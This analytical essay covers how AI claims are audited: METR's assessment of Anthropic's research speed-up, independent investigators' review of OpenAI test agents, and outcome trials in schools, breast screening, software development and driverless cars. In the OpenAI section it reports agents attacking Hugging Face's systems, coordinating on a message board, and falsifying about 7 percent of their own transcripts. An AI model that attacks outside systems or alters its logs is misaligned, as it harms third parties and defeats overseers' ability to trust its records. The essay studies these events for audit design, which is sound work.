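If two systems each miss 20 percent of faults (p = 0.2), both miss 4 percent of faults when their misses are unrelated, 12 percent when the correlation ρ is 0.5, and 20 percent when ρ is 1, in which case the second system adds nothing. Adding more copies doesn't solve the problem, because n such systems are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds two when ρ is 0.5.

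An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three scores, since even a highly independent auditor can be misled by false records. The grade does not measure whether the auditor asked the right questions. Ghanem and Al-Bander write that a badly designed audit with a high grade produces only well-supported but irrelevant findings.

### Research acceleration at Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that discussed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought the overall factor could plausibly exceed two.

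METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Less than two" is accurate, but many readers would have imagined a much lower number. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, something readers of the public version had much less reason to suspect.

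METR also made its own estimate, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had a team at Anthropic equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's AI, mostly for analysing data.

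METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. Using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, METR estimated a factor of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestion that the lower figure might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

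The public can see these figures but not most of the evidence behind the conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

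A reader therefore knows roughly what is missing, but cannot judge whether METR interpreted it correctly. This gap is significant because METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Although the estimate rests on extensive internal evidence, for everyone outside METR it is closer to a well-informed expert's opinion.

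The amount of redaction is a poor guide to an assessment's strength. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic redacted nothing from their review. But they based this lighter review solely on the company's internal report, and the company could have vetoed its publication. There may have been nothing to redact because they saw so much less.

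### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found during six days at OpenAI's offices. The visit was originally planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice.

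They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they for internal use, testing or release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the main actions, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did this change?
5. Did they try to hide what they did?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question and set the dates the investigation covered. The scope excluded whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how far the security breach went, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and remedies were adequate. The report therefore can't support a claim that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

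On the first two visits, Wijk and colleagues worked with about 285 transcripts of what individual agents had done and thought. OpenAI had selected these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they were a poor guide to how the agents behaved overall. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The researchers already had some of these. They also had the messages from the board and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

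To check whether the larger set was complete, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the message board. Because many transcripts had gaps, the data captured a little over 90 percent of that activity. This was a good check, although OpenAI supplied both sets of records. The researchers could request more data, but they had no direct access to the company's systems and couldn't run the main model involved.

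OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of redaction. But they found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts. The examples they found were all small, obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. Those parts of the record do not even reach grade 1 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, because the agents could alter them.

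The transcripts were also far too long for the three researchers to read, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although about 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The model made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was describing. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that it might even have misled them deliberately.

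Under the lowest-score rule, an investigation that relies on the model it is investigating would probably get the bottom grade. That seems too harsh for the whole report, because Wijk and colleagues checked some findings by hand, and Ghanem and Al-Bander treat a human who repeats an important check as sharing no components with the audited system. Wijk and colleagues' answer about whether the agents collaborated is also stronger than their impressions of how the agents reasoned, because they could support it with the agents' own messages. Grading each finding separately would show this difference.

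OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited the public report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They stated that the report noted any other redaction important to their conclusions.

The researchers took no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 of free API credits. They also disclosed that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions while drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions. Still, an investigator who takes no fee may depend on a company's goodwill for the next invitation, and financial accounts would not show that pressure.

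In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) cite the short visit, the fixed questions and the lack of access to the main model as examples of how little authority outside auditors have. The criticism is fair, but their summary omits that OpenAI extended the visit and supplied more data when the researchers asked.

### The companies' reasons for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to limit what auditors see and publish. Goyal and colleagues include the need to protect trade secrets and personal data. They note that even API access can let someone work out a model's characteristics, extract its training data, copy its abilities into another model or get around its safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives similar reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety: some of the information could help malicious people,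 and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

There is also a safety argument for the redactions in METR's assessment. If METR published how Anthropic speeds up its research, competitors could copy the methods, and the whole industry might move faster. Because much outside access is voluntary, strict demands for publication could also lead companies to stop offering it.

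But a company can also use its right to redact to hide an embarrassing fact, and readers cannot tell why it redacted something. Most proposed solutions let someone outside the company see the secret material and report their conclusions to everyone else.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. AI tools could summarise or analyse material too sensitive for even these members to read, although an auditor who used the company's own model for this would face the problem of shared mistakes. The company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

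Evaluators already use parts of this approach. When METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, it received a version that included five passages left out of the public one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), based on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a statement that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. Such a statement keeps a company from quietly removing the most important evidence, provided that the evaluator is honest and saw that evidence.

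In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment, and Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic wants evaluators to be experts in the most capable models and to hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

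These arrangements shift some of the public's trust from the company to the evaluator, which is reasonable if the evaluator is competent and loses nothing by reporting bad news. It is harder to protect evaluators from such losses while the company decides whom to invite. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that staff wait before moving between a company and its auditor. Enforceable access rights would go further, because auditors could then publish unwelcome findings without losing access.

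Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and a larger number of outsiders who are more independent but have less access. When evidence is as ambiguous as Anthropic's, a company could get some of the benefits of both by letting a second evaluator examine the same secret material without seeing the first one's conclusions. If both estimated a factor of about two, the public would have more reason to believe it, and the company would not have to publish the details.

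## Does correct performance show that outcomes improve?

An independent auditor with full access to a school's dropout predictor could confirm every prediction and still not know how many pupils would have dropped out if the school hadn't used it. Some researchers still treat accurate predictions as good evidence of benefit, while others insist on an estimate of outcomes without the system.

### The case for trusting accuracy

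For some decisions, prediction is the only hard part. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella knows that umbrellas work and only needs to know whether it will rain. Economists call such cases "prediction policy problems". A school that already knows tutoring helps may likewise need only a list of pupils to tutor. Perdomo (2024) writes in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* that risk scores in many fields rest on a pervasive belief that better predictions lead to better decisions and therefore higher welfare.

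Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, worked out when this belief is justified. Suppose a model makes one prediction per person, and the help that follows a warning reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion. Then

outcomes prevented = (1 − ρ) × true positives

Here ρ is a person's risk with help divided by the risk without it. The true positives are the flagged people who would have had the bad outcome without help. An auditor can count them in records from before the system went into use. If help halves the risk, a model with 100 true positives prevents 50 bad outcomes and a model with 80 prevents 40. The first model prevents 25 percent more even if nobody knows ρ.

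The number of true positives is also the most bad outcomes that the warnings could prevent. If a model finds 60 of a school's 100 future dropouts, its vendor can't truthfully claim that acting on the warnings would keep 70 of them in school. Accuracy can therefore be enough to refute an exaggerated claim about outcomes, but it can't confirm that a smaller claim is true.

Comparing models by accuracy may not show which one helps more if some people respond to help better than others. Schuler and colleagues imagine two models that each find 100 of 200 high-risk patients. One finds patients who are too ill for treatment to work, and the other finds patients who would recover if treated. The models are equally accurate, but only the second does much good. The same could happen in a school if the easiest dropouts to predict are pupils who have already accepted full-time jobs.

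When a system makes predictions every hour, one of its warnings may change a patient's treatment. After that, the old records no longer show what data the model would receive next.

### Accurate predictions and scarce help

Suppose 100 of a school's 1,000 pupils would drop out without help, and help keeps one in ten of them in school. A perfect predictor flags those 100, but staff have time to help only 50, so help keeps 5 in school. A weaker predictor also flags 100 pupils, but only 60 of them would drop out without help. If the school saves enough money by using the weaker predictor to hire more staff and help all 100, help keeps 6 in school.

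With equal staffing, the perfect predictor would prevent more dropouts. If staff could help 50 pupils from either list, the 50 from the weaker list would include about 30 future dropouts, and the help would keep 3 of them in school. But the number kept in school depends on how many pupils the staff can help and how well the help works, which an accuracy test doesn't measure.

Perdomo compares the gain from helping slightly more people with the gain from predicting slightly better. In his simplest model, the benefit of help follows a normal distribution, the predictor explains a share γ² of the variation in benefit, and there is enough help for a share α of the population. The ratio of the two gains is

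γ / α

If the predictor explains 4 percent of the variation and the school can help 5 percent of its pupils, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.05, or 4. Expanding help is then the better use of money unless it costs more than four times as much as improving the predictor. This result applies only where help mostly does good and the planner knows the costs. It would not apply to an invasive medical test, where a good prediction also protects people from unnecessary harm.

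*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) found in a simulation that scarcity can even reverse the ranking of two models. The study used records of 85,160 patient encounters at eight New York hospitals to compare two models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A common measure of such models is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not. A widely available commercial model had an AUC of 0.826, and a model the researchers trained had an AUC of 0.806.

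The simulation repeatedly drew 200 patients, about as many as one physician assistant covers in a shift. Chan and colleagues assumed that a warning raises the chance that the assistant tries to check on a patient from 10 to 60 percent. When the assistant had time to check on only 10 to 30 patients, the model with the lower AUC led to timely checks on 13.1 percent more sepsis cases on average, and up to 22.8 percent more.

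The AUC gives equal weight to every threshold at which a hospital might send a warning, but a busy hospital would use only a few of them, and the model with the lower AUC was better at those. The result is a good reason not to rely on a single general score, but it does not show that accuracy is unimportant. The choice of threshold mattered even more. With too few warnings, the assistant had time to spare, and with too many, less urgent cases took up time needed for more urgent ones. As a result, common fixed thresholds lost up to 40 percent of the achievable benefit.

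No patient's treatment changed in this study. The 10 and 60 percent figures came from consulting a clinician rather than observing staff, and the simulation counted checks but did not measure deaths. A hospital would need its own records of how staff respond to warnings before it could claim that outcomes improve.

People may also gain little from correct output. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a randomised trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent on written medical cases. Physicians who could consult it scored 76 percent, and those who could not scored 74. Testing a model alone, even a newer one, would not show what physicians do with its answers. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, describe a pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers were given a tool for recommending programmes to jobseekers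 and largely ignored it. Liu and colleagues conclude that evaluators should treat a prediction system as a change of policy and judge it by the decisions and outcomes that follow.

### Ways to estimate the counterfactual

Let Y(1) be 1 if a pupil would graduate with the software in use and 0 otherwise, and let Y(0) be the same for a school without it. The software's effect on that pupil is Y(1) − Y(0), but nobody can observe both. An outcome claim is usually about the average effect:

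E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

In a randomised trial, researchers assign the software at random, so the groups with and without it are alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded, such as motivation. The difference between their graduation rates is therefore an unbiased estimate of the software's effect. Schuler and colleagues point out that warning systems suit this design well, because the software can calculate every score and suppress the warnings for one group. A hospital can also randomly assign which of two models sends the warnings.

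Being assigned the software is different from using it. Suppose that 10 percent of pupils drop out at schools without the software and 9 percent at schools with it, so the effect of assignment is 1 percentage point. If teachers opened the warnings for only half the pupils, the effect on those pupils was larger:

effect of use = effect of assignment / share who used it because of the assignment = 1 / 0.5 = 2 points

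The calculation assumes that the software helped only where teachers opened the warnings, and that no one at the other schools had access. Comparing pupils by whether their teachers opened the warnings would be a mistake, because teachers who open warnings may be more attentive anyway.

A school deciding whether to buy the software should mainly care about the effect of assignment, since its own teachers will be busy too. A vendor who says the warnings work when teachers read them is making a claim about the effect of use.

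If nobody ran a trial, a regression discontinuity design may provide similar evidence. It requires a rule with a cut-off, such as a score below which a pupil gets a warning. Pupils just below the cut-off are nearly the same as pupils just above it, so a sudden jump in graduation rates at the cut-off is probably an effect of the warning. The method provides little evidence about pupils far from the cut-off.

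### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

The most thorough study of a dropout predictor's effect used this method. It examined the Dropout Early Warning System, which Wisconsin's education department launched in 2012. The system uses more than 40 facts about pupils and their schools, including attendance, test scores and family income, to estimate each pupil's probability of graduating from high school on time. It also labels about 11 percent of pupils high risk, about 6 percent moderate risk and the rest low risk. School counsellors mainly use the labels to decide which new pupils to look at first.

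*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examines the scores and graduation records of about 215,000 pupils in four cohorts, all of whom the system had scored in eighth grade. Nearly 97 percent of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of those labelled moderate-risk and just under 70 percent of those labelled high-risk. The AUC was 0.80. The scores underestimated pupils' chances of graduating but ranked pupils in roughly the right order, which is what counsellors need. The claim that the system sorts pupils by risk is therefore well supported.

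To find out whether the labels improved graduation, Perdomo and colleagues used the way the department assigns them. The system adds a margin of about 0.03 to each score, and a pupil whose adjusted score is below 0.785 gets the high-risk label. A pupil with an estimated probability of 0.754 would usually be labelled high risk, and one with 0.756 moderate risk. For pupils close to the line, the researchers fitted

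Y = a + τD + b(u − 0.785) + d(u − 0.785)D

where Y is 1 for a pupil who graduated on time, u is the adjusted score and D is 1 for the high-risk label. The number τ is the jump at the line. They did the same for the line between low and moderate risk.

| Change of label | Distance from the line | Pupils | Estimated effect on graduation (percentage points) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
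| Moderate to high | Within 0.01 | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Moderate to high | Within 0.005 | 952 | +5.7 | −4.0 to +15.5 |
| Moderate to high | Within 0.02 | 3,461 | +2.4 | −2.5 to +7.3 |
| Low to moderate | Within 0.01 | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to +7.1 |

An increase of 4.8 points would be impressive, about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect or slight harm. Although the data set is enormous, fewer than 2,000 pupils were close enough to the line for the main comparison. Perdomo and colleagues consider the result robust to the choice of distance from the line, since every interval includes zero. However, the estimate halves in the widest group, so 4.8 is a rough guide at best.

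There was no sign that anyone had manipulated scores to move pupils across the cutoff, and pupils on either side had similar backgrounds. A second test checked whether adding the system's predictions to the same facts about pupils improved forecasts of graduation, as it should if the predictions had changed what happened. It didn't, though this test depends on the predictions varying more or less at random from year to year.

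Even a clear jump would not show that more pupils graduated overall. Counsellors with fixed hours may help a pupil labelled high-risk by taking time from one labelled moderate-risk. If the labels raised graduation by 2.4 points just below the line and lowered it by 2.4 points just above, the estimated effect would be 4.8 points, although the total number of graduates near the line had not changed.

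The biggest gap is in the records of what schools did. The only usage data were log-ins by school district from 2018 to 2021, because software changes had made earlier data unavailable. About two-thirds of districts logged in each year, and Perdomo and colleagues limited their main analysis to districts that logged in every year. But a district can download every score in one visit, and a log-in doesn't show whether a counsellor then spoke to anyone. The four year groups also received their eighth-grade scores before 2018, so the log-ins don't show whether anyone looked at those scores at the time.

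If the true effect is zero, nobody can tell whether staff ignored the warnings, had no help to offer, or offered help that failed, and each problem would need a different remedy.

Perdomo and colleagues also trained a model that used only facts about schools and districts. Of the 11 percent of pupils it ranked at highest risk, 68 percent graduated, compared with 61 percent of the equivalent group from a model that also used individual data. They argue that if help raised the chance of graduating by five percentage points for every pupil on either list, both lists would produce equally many extra graduates. Their data can't establish that help works equally well for both groups, and the simpler list would miss struggling pupils at good schools. Still, the argument is a good reason to ask how much a vendor's extra accuracy would improve outcomes.

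Randomised trials of similar systems have had mixed results. Perdomo and colleagues describe one in 73 schools, with roughly 38,000 pupils, that found slightly less chronic absence after a year but no effect on suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. But a six-year trial at Georgia State University, cited by Liu and colleagues, found that data-driven advising raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. Students in that trial got advice as well as predictions, so the result is evidence about the two combined.

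### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial in Sweden is a much stronger test of an outcome claim. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

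The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if the woman had no further screening scheduled. These cancers are often aggressive, and the screening may have missed them. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

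MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tested whether the new method was worse by more than a set margin, here 20 percent. The method passed because the upper limit of the confidence interval, 1.18, is below 1.20. The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes ratios above 1. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases" and reports 12 percent fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93. That is true of the women in the trial, but a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance.

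Other results were clearer. Sánchez, who summarises all three of the trial's main analyses, reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, while reading workload fell by 44 percent. Screening correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer in both groups. A health service can therefore claim with confidence that this method finds more cancers with less work and no more false alarms.

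The trial has not yet shown that using AI in breast cancer screening saves lives. None of the three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have caused harm. The AI group had about 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 women but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably have come to light at a later screening, later still, or never. The benefit of finding them early depends on which of these would have happened.

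### Developers who would not work without AI

A trial of software developers shows that people can badly misjudge an outcome and that a good study design can stop working. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which METR ran with 16 experienced developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each task. Because the developers defined the tasks first, they could not make AI look better by splitting the work into smaller pieces afterwards.

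The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 39 percent. A company that surveyed these developers would have reported a large time saving even though AI had slowed them down.

The trial measured the effect of allowing developers to use AI, since they could choose not to use it. Screen recordings helped the researchers check that developers followed the rules, but the developers reported their own working times. They used tools from early 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the result is a poor guide to what current models do.

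In August 2025 METR began a larger trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and 4 percent less for new recruits (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

METR considers these figures unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this selection problem worse. The tasks on which AI saved the most time were therefore the most likely to be missing, and METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger.

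Randomisation makes two groups of tasks comparable, but only among the tasks that people submit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, attempts to account for the missing tasks and developers, and estimates a 20 percent speedup using values deliberately chosen to favour AI. The estimated speedup therefore depends heavily on assumptions about unrecorded work.

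METR is considering running shorter trials with higher pay, and choosing the tasks itself. It could also randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each developer either always or never uses AI. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Some outcome claims are impractical to test by randomisation. For example, a city's journeys aren't randomly assigned to human drivers and driverless cars. The driverless taxi company Waymo instead compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than this benchmark, a reduction of 82 percent.

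These figures imply about 1,026 expected crashes and 185 actual ones. If there were no real reduction, the benchmark would have to overstate expected crashes more than fivefold. The comparison is therefore convincing even without randomisation, whereas in Wisconsin a small bias could have created or hidden the whole effect.

For the benchmark to be fair, the human and driverless miles must come from similar roads and periods, because a motorway mile differs from a mile in a city centre. Waymo (2026) says it compares drivers in the same areas over the same period and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so the result doesn't extend to country lanes.

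A comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers must also count the same events for both. People often don't report minor collisions, while Waymo's cars record them. In an earlier version of Waymo's data, 43 percent of the collisions it reported to the federal government changed the car's speed by less than one mile per hour, and Waymo acknowledged that it could not estimate with much certainty how often human drivers have such collisions. Crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag are a better basis for comparison.

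It takes more miles to measure a change in rare events precisely. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than the benchmark, a difference of 55. That implies about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 85 to 99 percent because of chance alone, even if the benchmark is exactly right.

An outside analysis is useful because Waymo chose its own benchmark. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places and years, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). It found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile overall, but Waymo's crash rate in Austin was higher than human drivers', which is a reason to publish figures for each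 city. The smaller overall reduction does not contradict Waymo's, because the institute used an earlier period and counted a wider class of crashes.

This evidence doesn't show that Waymo has made a city's roads safer overall. The average for human drivers includes drunk drivers, and some of Waymo's passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or a taxi with a careful driver. Showing a citywide improvement would require comparing the city's total crashes with and without the service.

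### Records for an outcome claim

An auditor who wants to check whether a system improved outcomes needs four kinds of records.

| Record | Why the auditor needs it | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|
| Who was assigned the system or a warning, and by what rule | To find a comparable group without it | Scores, labels and the cut-off |
| Who saw the output, and when | To separate the effect of assignment from the effect of use | District log-ins, 2018 to 2021 only |
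| What they did next | To learn whether staff acted, and what help people received | None |
| Outcomes for everyone, including people who were not flagged | To estimate the counterfactual and notice if help moved from one group to another | On-time graduation for about 215,000 pupils |

Outcomes for unflagged people are easy to neglect, because a vendor's success stories are about people the system flagged. If a school keeps records only of tutored pupils and 90 percent of them graduate, nobody can tell whether as many would have graduated without tutoring. The records must also include people who left the trial or moved away, since they may differ from those who stayed.

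As with an agent's logs, nobody can fill the gaps in these records afterwards. Moodle's claim about outcomes couldn't be verified for lack of studies, but a university could run its own study by logging which teachers saw which warnings and switching the warnings on first in some randomly chosen courses.

### Trials of models that keep changing

Trials are slow and AI models change quickly, so by the time a trial shows that a product worked, the company may have discontinued it. MASAI enrolled its first participant in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. The trial used version 1.7 of its software, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, which evaluates version 2.1. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a developer in METR's first trial wrote that anyone still citing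 the trial's result three months later would be making a mistake.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the model version during a trial, monitoring whether people follow their assignment, and stating which people, tasks and version the result covers. It also warns that members of the control group may use AI on their own, which would make a useful system look ineffective. For new causal claims, it sets a demanding threshold of p < 0.005. The MASAI trial's increase in detected cancers (p = 0.0021) would meet that threshold, but its improvement in sensitivity (p = 0.031) would not.

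A company can also keep a trial running through updates. A hospital could permanently withhold warnings for a small random share of patients or, if that would be unethical, randomly assign patients to the old or new version. Each update would then produce its own comparison. This works best for outcomes that appear within days, such as timely treatment. A school has to wait years to see who graduates, and attendance, which it can measure sooner, is only a partial substitute.

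The effect of the help may also change more slowly than the model does. If a trial finds that tutoring keeps one in ten at-risk pupils in school, the school can test a new predictor on old records and use the formula from Schuler and colleagues to estimate its benefit. With enough tutors, a predictor that finds 70 future dropouts instead of 60 should keep about 7 pupils in school instead of 6. Here accuracy is good evidence of benefit because a trial has already measured the effect of tutoring.

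This shortcut fails if the extra people the new model finds respond differently. The newer version of the breast-screening software gave its highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1 percent. The share of interval cancers given that score hardly changed, at 44.5 percent compared with 45.0. The update therefore mainly helped the software flag cancers that radiologists had already found, so a hospital could not assume that the update would reduce the number of cancers radiologists missed.

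## Can the ethics of a system's use be measured?

Evidence that a system benefits people doesn't settle whether its use is ethical. A trial might show that a school's software keeps more pupils in school, but the pupils could still have good reasons to object to it. All the extra graduates might come from one group, or nobody might have told the pupils that their race affected their scores. People disagree about what would settle an ethics claim. Some want to turn each claim into a test with a numerical result. Others think the institution must also justify using the system at all, which requires having a lawful purpose, getting consent or offering a way to object, and considering what the people affected think.

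### The case for tests

People usually can't tell from their own case whether a scoring system discriminates. A defendant with a high risk score doesn't know what score someone of another race with the same record would have received. ProPublica could find the racial disparity in COMPAS risk scores only by counting cases, because the developer's ethics principles would not have revealed it. As Smola and Smola (2026) recount in *The Pokémon Theorem*, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were labeled high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants.

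A numerical promise is also harder to evade. An employer that says only that it "values fairness" can answer any complaint by describing its good intentions. If it promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80 percent of the highest group's, anyone with the records can check whether it kept the promise. Two auditors who apply that rule to the same records should get the same answer, but they might disagree about whether the employer treated its applicants with respect.

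Supporters of tests can add that much of what the other side wants can also be counted. A school can record how many families received a notice before the software scored their children, how many objected, and how many objections changed a decision.

### The case for reasons

Most fairness tests compare groups, so a system can pass by treating every group equally badly. If a court's software wrongly detained one in five harmless defendants of every race, its false positive rates would be equal across races, but each person wrongly detained would still have a grievance.

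Mukundan and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act prohibits systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as facial expressions, in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A vendor can't avoid the ban by proving that its emotion detector is equally accurate for men and women.

Mukundan and colleagues' main argument concerns systems that are legal and accurate. A hiring model, for example, judges an applicant by how other people behaved. They argue that dignity requires the employer to take the applicant seriously as an individual, and that autonomy requires a real opportunity to challenge the result and present other evidence. The employer has to explain why other people's behavior is a proper basis for treating the applicant this way. The applicant should not have to prove a "true" level of diligence, since nobody can observe it.

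Mukundan and colleagues draw these principles from *Puttaswamy*, a 2017 privacy judgment by the Supreme Court of India, and extend them from the collection of information to the conclusions an institution draws from it. Courts often decide whether an intrusion is proportionate by weighing its benefits against its harms. Under their proposal, a benefit that depends on an inference would count only as far as evidence supports the inference. An employer who defended intrusive scoring on the grounds that it improves recruitment would need evidence that the scores measure what the employer claims.

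That condition matters because almost any institution can write a paragraph about its legitimate purpose. Consent also means little if a pupil can't change schools or a job applicant fears being rejected for refusing. Justifications therefore need checking as much as test results do, and the right evidence depends on the kind of ethics claim the institution has made.

### Disclosure, legal compliance and fairness

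Disclosure of AI use is part of a product's design, so an auditor can usually check it using screens, manuals and notices. Moodle's own screenshots showed that it hadn't kept its promise to label AI. The news organisation The Markup compared the inputs of Wisconsin's dropout predictor with the guide that the state gave to schools. According to its *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, the guide never mentioned that race, gender and eligibility for free or cheaper school lunches were important inputs. This kind of evidence is easy to gather and fairly conclusive, but it can't establish that people understood a notice or could do anything about it.

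Verifying a claim of legal compliance requires records of what the institution did as well as what it built. The GDPR, for example, limits the purposes for which an organisation may use personal data. To check compliance, an auditor would compare the purpose stated to families with records of how staff used the scores, and would also need the legal basis for processing each type of data. Wisconsin built its prediction system to help pupils graduate, but some middle schools in the city of Racine used the predictions to choose pupils for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive pupils to a separate classroom. European law doesn't apply to Racine, but the case shows a change of purpose that nobody could have found in the code.

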